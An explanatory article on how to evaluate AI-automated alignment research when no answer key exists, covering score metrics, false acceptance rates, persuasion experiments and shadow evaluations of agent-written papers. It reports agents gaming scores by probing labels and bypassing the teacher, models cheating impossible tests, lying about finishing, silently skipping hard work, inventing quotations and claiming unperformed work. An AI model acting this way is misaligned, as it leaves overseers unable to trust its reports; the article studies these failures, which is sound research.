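# Judging open-ended automated alignment research without ground truth

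## Which alignment research has no checkable answer?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. It includes training methods that make a model less likely to deceive, experiments on how models behave under pressure, mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency, and arguments about how a more capable system might go wrong. Until recently people did all of this work, but AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments over many steps, now do a growing part of it. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude already writes almost all of the research code at Anthropic, its developer, and does most of the reading of test transcripts there.

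An automated researcher is of little use unless someone can tell its good results from its bad ones. A computer can score some alignment research against a ground truth, an answer known to be correct, but much alignment research has no such answer.

### A fixed score and an open mandate

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the narrow task of raising one number. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels training examples for a larger, stronger one. This imitates the position of people who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The weak model's labels contain mistakes, and the aim is to find a training method that brings out the strong model's abilities despite them.

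The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let *w* be the weak teacher's accuracy on a held-out test, *c* the accuracy of the strong student after training on correct labels, and *s* the accuracy of the same student after training by the new method. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' ideas could be ranked by score, without anyone having to judge them.

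Having a score did not remove the need for judgement. Some agents worked out the correct label for a problem by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and seeing how the score moved. On a set of coding problems they ran the code, which bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student. One of the best methods gained half a point on Anthropic's production training system, which was within the noise. But another test of the same kind, which scores the method on fresh data, can expose these faults.

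An open mandate is an instruction that lets an AI researcher choose its own questions as well as its methods. Wen and colleagues let their agents propose hypotheses and design experiments without a set workflow, but this was not an open mandate because the question was fixed, which meant the agents' work could still be scored. Under an open mandate, an agent might be told to find a good way of making progress on supervising superhuman systems, and propose studying weak-to-strong supervision with PGR as the measure. Collin Burns and colleagues made that proposal in 2023. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives it as an example of the kind of idea that agents may generate at a later stage of automation.

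PGR can't help score this proposal, because the proposal is that PGR is worth raising. The judge has to decide whether a small model teaching a larger one is enough like a person supervising a superhuman system for success in the first case to be evidence about the second, and no test set contains the answer. Discussing the nine-agent experiment in *Import AI 454*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that "the true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

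### Three kinds of research, sorted by how people evaluate them

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the questions an evaluator asks. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, the evaluator asks whether a clearly defined quantity improved. Much research on making AI more capable is of this kind, as is the task that Wen and colleagues set.

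In normal science, evaluators ask looser questions, such as whether the experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions. He credits steady contact with experiments that can show an idea to be wrong, and formal method, by which he means checking mathematics and logic, even when only humans do the checking. Fields get harder to evaluate as these supports weaken. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

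Conceptual research is research that people have to judge mainly by thinking about its arguments, because neither experiment nor proof can currently settle it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes identifying new dangers, criticising approaches that nobody can yet test, and setting overall strategy.

Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how a piece of work can be evaluated, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast about the year 2040 does count, even though it has a definite right answer, because nobody can know that answer when deciding whether to rely on the forecast. Work can therefore stop being conceptual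 once there is a way to check it. Early papers on how to supervise stronger models were conceptual when they appeared, and researchers have since tested some of their claims.

Carlsmith rates the human record on conceptual questions as weak, citing how widely and how long people have disagreed about them. But he adds that analytic philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about which conclusions are true. He wants AI systems to work at the level of the best human experts, and for that, recognising good work might almost be enough. This is much less reassuring for someone who plans to act on a conclusion, because an excellent argument can still reach a false conclusion.

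### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues use a scale from Leike that runs from crisp to fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success and answers on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

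A fuzzy task isn't necessarily hard to judge. Almost anybody can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. The paper's concern is hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. More opinions tend to cancel out random errors, but when reviewers err in the same direction, more opinions only add confidence to the mistake. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. They accepted it widely on little evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

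This scale does not exactly match Carlsmith's division, because he sorts work by the checks available, while Bowkis and colleagues ask how well people judge it. A conceptual argument is easy to supervise if it obviously contradicts itself, and an experimental result can be very hard to supervise once someone uses it to draw a conclusion about a system that does not exist yet.

Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research lies at the difficult end. Leike agrees that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and he concedes that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But he thinks researchers have already made many areas measurable. They can measure weak-to-strong supervision with PGR and the behaviour of released models with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving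 and a third grades the transcript. He suggests that in other areas people could write a scoring rubric and refine it until it is hard to cheat. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small part of their time on decisions that rest on research taste.

Bowkis and colleagues, however, point out that work that looks well defined can still involve a lot of judgement. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenario, interpret what happened and decide how to present it. The time spent on a task is also a poor guide to its importance. A researcher may choose a measure in an afternoon, and any flaw in it then affects all the work that optimises against it. Leike's examples do show that the measurable part of the field is large and can grow, but they don't settle who should judge the measures.

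### From a proof to a research direction

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because readers have strong, settled ways of checking it. Models do produce convincing proofs that are false, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but a patient expert can find the bad step. Definitions are harder to check. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues set out a formal theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. A reader can verify the theorems and still wonder whether the formalism captures good reasoning, and Carlsmith lists this work as conceptual.

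A training method can be checked by its scores if someone has already chosen the benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one scored zero. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

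These failures were picked because public benchmarks for them exist. The paper contrasts them with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Even so, a benchmark is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the property that matters. A better score on a deception benchmark means fewer lies in the situations the benchmark contains, and how well that improvement generalizes to other situations is again a fuzzy question.

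The two schemes differ on how to classify the interpretation of an experiment. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model against displaying bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid its cheating without removing it. Carlsmith treats interpreting such a finding as normal science, since any interpretation makes predictions that further experiments can test. But an alignment researcher usually wants to know what the finding implies for a new, more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a "model organism", a model in which researchers have deliberately induced a fault to study it. Somebody must judge how relevant the result is to whether the next system is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Experts may well disagree, and nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would be to put the system where it could do serious harm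 and watch what it does. The interpretation is therefore fuzzy, and it is also hard to supervise for the conclusions that matter most.

A new threat model, meaning an account of how AI could cause harm, is conceptual when it is first proposed. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might produce a system that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the one its trainers used. A judge at the time could check whether each step followed and whether the authors had overlooked something, but had no actual case to examine. Carlsmith observes that more capable models have since made it possible to test some hypotheses from what was once a theoretical discussion of deceptive systems.

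Proposed research directions are even harder to judge, because the judge must assess an argument and also guess what years of work on it would yield. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, which includes judging whether the field as a whole is exploring widely enough. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a rare case where experts' expectations could be checked against a score. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, while many ideas that sounded principled did not work. These are the researchers' impressions, not a measured error rate. They suggest that a plausible case for a direction is weak evidence that it will work, though a judge under an open mandate may have no other evidence.

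### Judging the work and judging where it came from

A judge can examine both the work and whatever produced it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the physics, or can look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

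Most real judgements mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a long, consistent alibi, partly because of the detail and partly because the suspect does not seem capable of inventing so much. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence. Similarly, scientists who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right. They have less reason to think this of an AI system, so an equally careful reading of its paper justifies less confidence.

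Tasks that people can check can provide evidence about the process. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns from the easiest level of physics problems. If it also does well on the next level, which people can still mark, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark. Researchers can also try to look inside a model for signs of what it is attempting to do. Both kinds of evidence are weaker if the model is deliberately shaping what its examiners see.

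Chen and colleagues built process checks into their narrow task. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any result, a second model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and they excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating. It helped that they could define cheating in advance, which is harder when the agent chooses the question. In earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith described large parts of the problem as coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs. He would now automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how the rest is judged.

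Conceptual work still needs a judge, a person or model that decides whether to accept it. An important measure of a judge is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong work it accepts. The most familiar method is expert review, in which specialists read and grade the finished work. A judge can instead rate one argument at a time, which may be easier than assessing the conclusion it supports. In a debate, two instances of a model argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. Cross-examination means questioning whoever made a claim, often in separate sessions and often using other models, to expose contradictions or unsupported steps. Later experiments can settle some claims that were untestable when first made. Human or AI forecasters can also predict how useful an idea will be, and people can score those predictions once the results are known.

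## Why does wrong work convince reviewers, and how is a judging method tested?

When most submitted work is wrong, a judge with a fairly low false acceptance rate can still accept more wrong work than sound work. Suppose AI agents write 100 drafts, of which 10 are sound, and a judge accepts 9 of the sound drafts and 18 (20 per cent) of the 90 unsound ones. Only a third of the 27 accepted drafts are sound.

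More generally, let *b* be the share of drafts that are sound, *t* the share of sound drafts that the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then

sound share of accepted work = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the agents learn what this judge tends to accept, it might accept 60 per cent of their unsound drafts. It would then accept 54 unsound drafts along with the same 9 sound ones, and the sound share would fall to 9 in 63, or 14 per cent. For nine in ten accepted drafts to be sound, the judge could accept only 1 of the 90 unsound drafts, a false acceptance rate of about 1 per cent. Better authors would also raise the sound share. If half the drafts were sound and the false acceptance rate were still 20 per cent, the judge would accept 45 sound drafts and 10 unsound ones.

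Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these separate rates. The first judge in the example decides 81 of the 100 drafts correctly, but a useless judge who rejected every draft would decide 90 correctly.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of the mistakes AI agents make in research than of the mistakes people make.

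One reason wrong work convinces reviewers is that training selects for approval. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which rewards correct work where people judge well. On a hard-to-supervise task, it also rewards mistakes that raters miss and removes the ones they notice, so the remaining errors are those reviewers are worst at catching. Much the same happens without any training if someone generates fifty drafts and submits the one a reviewer likes best. Human researchers also write to please referees, so the difference between them and models is one of degree.

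Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. Experienced reviewers look first where their colleagues tend to go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for covert misbehaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer may not look for it because a human researcher is unlikely to make it. Subtler leaks are possible because models can identify who wrote a text from very slight clues.

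A larger volume of drafts makes the problem worse. At a constant false acceptance rate, ten times as many drafts means ten times as many accepted errors. The rate is also likely to rise, because reviewers with more to read have less time for each draft.

A more speculative reason is that a method for aligning a future superhuman system might rest on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns across more data than anyone could read. If so, reviewers could not find the wrong step even with unlimited time.

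Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI studies to share errors, which matters most when someone combines the studies' results. Sabotage by a model would make all of these problems worse, but each can occur without it.

They conclude only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human work. They base this on several narrower findings and do not directly compare undetected errors in AI and human research.

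### Unfinished work and false proofs

Models sometimes claim to have succeeded when they have not. Bowkis and colleagues quote two figures from developers' reports on their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible tasks are useful because any claim of success must be false. But the figures measure how often the model doing the work misreports it, and a reviewer might catch most of these cases.

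Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, often runs agents unattended on long tasks that no program can grade. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he described his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published result about language models, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been visible. If he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't.

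Greenblatt also found that these reports could fool a second model reviewing them, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs with cheating got less done but looked better, so the reviewer's opinion was a poor guide to real progress. A judge in this position may even prefer bad work to good work.

This is one person's experience, without measured rates, and Greenblatt says that he pushes models to their limits in a way most users don't. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there, who identified as probably one of the AI company employees Greenblatt was arguing against, objected to the essay's mood but not to any particular claim. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks like his. But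 he thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

Convincing errors are easier to study in mathematics, because an expert can eventually settle whether a proof works. Bowkis and colleagues cite *Gödel Test* (2025), in which Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5 one or two source papers for each of five conjectures in combinatorial optimisation and checked its reasoning in detail. Its solutions to the three easier problems were nearly correct. It failed on the fourth, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the same algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but failed in the analysis. A reviewer who recognised the right algorithm might well have trusted the proof that followed. Because Feldman and Karbasi did find the faults, their study is evidence that false proofs occur but gives little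 indication of how often experts accept them.

Newer models produce many more candidate proofs than anyone has checked. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and ran three successively stronger GPT models on them, giving each later model only the conjectures that were still unresolved. The models claimed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh instance of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84 per cent of the answers passed. Jenne and colleagues looked over the reviews for obvious problems but did not attempt expert verification, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is still unknown.

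Their sample also contains answers that are right only on a literal reading. One supposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a single-point graph, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". The people who stated the conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. A reviewer who checks only the logic would accept these answers. An agent under an open mandate could fail similarly, by answering the question as worded but missing the reason for asking it.

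### How persuasive are models when they are wrong?

Measuring a false acceptance rate requires questions with known answers. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States, and most quiz takers chatted online with a partner who tried to steer them to one of two answers. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners earned bonuses.

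When Claude argued for the wrong answer to a quiz question, people chose that answer 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent when a human argued for it. About a third of the questions were forecasts whose true answers were not yet known, so a recent trend was used instead. Without the forecasts, the figures are 40.0 and 28.2 per cent. People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2 per cent, so they would have got some questions wrong anyway. Scores were 55.1 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answers and 82.4 per cent when it argued for the right ones, so a persuasive author can also help a judge when the author is right.

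The experimenters had told the quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful, and about 91 per cent of those who talked to Claude recognised it as an AI. They were still more confident in their answers on average than people who worked alone (78.9 against 66.5 per cent). But they had three minutes per question and, unlike research reviewers, could not look anything up.

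*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised far more money for a charity than professional fundraisers who had worked on its behalf.

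The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. In ordinary conversations they made about 37 claims that a reader could fact-check. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely detect inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

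The participants were members of the public discussing policy, and their opinions had no right answer, so the study can't provide a false acceptance rate. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a reviewer usually gives a verdict soon after reading, when the effect is strongest. The result on claims also applies to research reports, because an agent can fill a report with far more claims than a reviewer has time to check. A strict word limit would be easy to test, though it would cut useful evidence along with padding.

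### Does training on approval make people worse judges?

The best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared the same language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a "reward model" to imitate human ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

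In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to examine and run it. The researchers knew the correct answers about the story from untimed readers, and they knew whether the programs were correct from a full set of software tests.

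Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. On the reading task, the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. On the programming task, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented quotations, and wrote programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

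This result now looks too weak to prove that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, though people often cite it as proof. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that on the reading task the reward models never saw the story, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. During training, the language model saw a version of the story cut so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the text lacked the information needed to answer. When the three researchers supplied the full text, switched to a newer model that could fit it and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

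Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the programming task or the human evaluation. The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They said they had withheld the story to imitate human raters who have no time to read it, and that many companies also train on shortened texts.

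The critique does not overturn the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it undermines the claim that normal training would have produced those models. For conceptual research, though, the faulty set-up may be close to the real one, because a rater who has nothing to check an argument against can reward only how good it sounds. Even this is uncertain, because when the critics used the newer model but withheld the missing text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

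### Is checking easier than producing?

Most plans for supervising automated research assume that work is easier to check than to produce. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. If alignment research were like this, people could supervise work that they could never have done themselves. Leike has long cited the relative ease of checking as a reason for optimism about automating the field. The scoring rubrics he suggests also depend on it, since someone has to recognise a cheat after seeing one. Carlsmith's hope that recognising good work might almost be enough rests on a similar assumption.

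Greenblatt doubts that the gap is large on the hardest tasks, where the work is conceptually confusing and experts disagree, so he expects a quick human check to achieve little there. Another reply to plans like Carlsmith's is that honest AI systems may still be unable to solve the hard problems, and may produce solutions that look good to people and to the systems themselves. Users notice when a model cuts corners on everyday tasks, which puts pressure on developers to fix it, but poor judgement about problems that nobody else can solve would be much harder to notice.

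The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. A reader can check a proof line by line, and if each step follows, the theorem holds. But a conceptual argument can go wrong by leaving something out, so checking each line isn't enough. The judge has to think of the missing consideration, which is much the same work as producing a better argument. The judge also has to decide whether the evidence is relevant, and a longer or clearer text may not make that easier.

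Cost also matters, because a machine now produces the work and a person often does the final check. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model, while expert review of the 125 answers was outside the project's scope. Even if an expert can check a proof in less time than it takes to find one, the check can cost far more than having a model generate another proof.

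Bowkis and colleagues take the middle position that splitting a hard judgement into parts is useful as long as people can judge each part better than the whole, even if some parts remain matters of opinion. They leave open how often people can do this in alignment research. An experiment could test it for particular kinds of work if somebody knows the right answers.

### Testing a judge when nobody knows the answer

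To measure a false acceptance rate, researchers need work they know to be wrong. They also need work they know to be sound, because otherwise a judge could score perfectly by rejecting everything. They have neither for conceptual research, so they use stand-in tasks where they know the answer and the judge does not.

These tests need to be fairly large. If a judge correctly rejects all of *n* unsound drafts, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its false acceptance rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a judge meets the 1 per cent standard from the example above would take around 270 unsound drafts, all correctly rejected. The tests also need drafts from authors who have had a chance to adapt to the judge, since a rate measured on ordinary drafts may not hold once agents start optimising against the judge.

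One kind of stand-in uses a gap in expertise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist cannot. The specialist supplies the answers, and researchers measure how much a method of review helps the non-specialist. The gap can also be in time. For example, some evaluators had three minutes for stories that others had read without a time limit.

In such a test, the judge lacks knowledge that another person already has, and could in principle learn it. At the frontier of alignment research, there may be no such person, and the specialists may all be wrong. A panel of physicists in 1880 would have marked belief in the aether as correct, and a judging method tuned to agree with them would have reproduced their mistake. Even a good answer key can contain errors. GPT-5's result on one of Feldman and Karbasi's problems differed from the one they had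 conjectured, and when they checked, they found that the error was in their conjecture.

Another source of answers is research that people finished after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have memorised the result, but the experimenters know it. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from such a project and measuring how well it continues the work. They also suggest using older, weaker models, because more results have appeared since their training ended. First Proof, a mathematics test that Jenne and colleagues describe, similarly uses sets of ten problems that its contributors had solved but not published. In the second set, the models' arguments on three problems differed from the known solution, so the graders could not simply compare the two, and experts had to referee the answers.

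Finished projects are a biased sample of research because they mostly concern questions that somebody managed to answer, while the conceptual questions that most need a good judge are still open. A known outcome may also be the wrong standard for judging a proposal. A well-chosen experiment can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and a judge who had backed it would be scored lower for a reasonable decision. The supply of finished projects for testing is also limited, because each new model may be trained on the results that researchers used to test the last one.

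Researchers can also plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. This directly measures which mistakes get through, how serious they are, and which kinds of review catch them. Experimenters can vary one flaw at a time and leave the rest of the text alone. However, they have to start from papers they trust, because if a paper already contained a mistake, a reviewer who correctly objected to it would seem to have raised a false alarm.

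Planted errors are also limited to what the person planting them can think of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe ranked a flawed case above a sound one 99.3 per cent of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a particular trigger. It did no better than chance on the errors that had emerged from the team's own training. The dispute over that training bears on how typical those errors were, but the probe's score on planted flaws still did not predict its failure on the errors that emerged in training.

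## How well do human experts judge finished research?

Experts still usually judge research by reading the finished paper. Several groups have had AI agents write whole papers and asked experts to grade them. The groups did this to measure the agents, but the results are also evidence about how well experts judge research.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper grade the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither submission was public at the time, so the agents could not have memorised the answer or looked it up.

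A team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute wrote one paper, on whether researchers can split a language model's persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and several colleagues wrote the other, on neural networks that classify the rows of a table from labelled examples, without retraining. Such a network can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct labels, would go off when accuracy fell but stay quiet when the change in the data was harmless.

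Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer and delegate work to other instances. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. The original authors wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches and advised on how much computing power it would take to answer. The experimenters stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

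People chose the question, so this was not quite an open mandate. But the agents chose their own hypotheses, data and methods, and no program could score the papers. Africa and Nguyen graded them on a conference review form.

| | Personas | Table classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
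| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, and its results did not hold when it added five more. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which comes close to assuming the result. Nguyen objected most to the agent's conclusion that no signal from inside the network could work, which it drew after trying a few that did not. The alarm it proposed instead scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

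Both reviewers also praised the agents' first hypotheses, which they thought resembled their own early ideas, and the literature reviews impressed them. Africa thought it was significant that a model trained only on the style of misaligned answers did not become misaligned more broadly, though this was a minor result.

### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why reasonable first ideas led to such weak papers, and identified five causes. One was poor judgement about what a publishable result needs. The agents began each time with their most ambitious idea, tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and gave up on any that failed, which left them with their weakest ideas.

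The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They failed to backtrack as well. The agent working on table classifiers rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, settled on arguing that no such alarm was possible. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their design may have encouraged this, since the agent had to deliver a paper and could not report failure.

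The agents also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors forecast how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the original authors would give a weak accept or better, but individual estimates ran from 10 per cent or less to 95 per cent. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Of the eleven who answered a question about specific events, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, which did not happen. Seven expected the agents to select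 or massage their results, but the experimenters found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. So even people who knew the set-up in detail had a poor idea of which faults to look for. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry about reviewers who rely on their experience of human mistakes.

Some experts blamed the software around the model and thought tighter guardrails would have solved part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by giving the table question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found and used a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the Claude agents had relied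 almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. This makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation, although the test was a single run on one question.

### What the original authors know, and what they may prefer

Nguyen's review shows how much it helps a reviewer to have worked on the same question. Nguyen already knew that the internal signals the agent had tried do not work, and so could accept the observations but reject the conclusion. Nguyen also recognised the proposed alarm as either one published method or part of another, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described different tests. A reviewer with only general knowledge of machine learning might have missed all three.

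The same familiarity may bias the verdict. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Africa's review includes a comment, marked as one to leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper misses the point of Africa's own paper, though the agent's paper could still be sound. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

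Bias is unlikely to explain these two verdicts, because the reviewers pointed to specific faults that other people can check. It would matter more for a borderline paper. One partial remedy is to rewrite all the work in a common style before experts see it. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a comparison of human and AI research ideas in which researchers did this. A shadow evaluation would also need someone other than the original authors to do some of the grading, which would lose some of the authors' expertise.

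The method has a further problem when applied to conceptual research. Nguyen knew from working with certain signals that they fail. A specialist who has spent months on an argument about how a future system might deceive its developers also knows the subject well, but has no comparable result to check an agent's paper against. If the specialist's view is wrong, a shadow evaluation would penalise an agent that reached the correct one.

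### Newer models, and standards set in advance

Two of the experimenters, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), wrote in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, with newer models and more papers. They also want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team. No follow-up results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

A different group, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on open scientific questions in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. About half of these were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails. The scientists also stated in advance what a successful paper would have to establish. An AI model turned their answers into detailed checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The agents saw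 every condition before they started.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. 114 papers also failed a separate integrity test, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own logs. GPT-6 Astra did best on this test, passing with 11 of its 15 papers.

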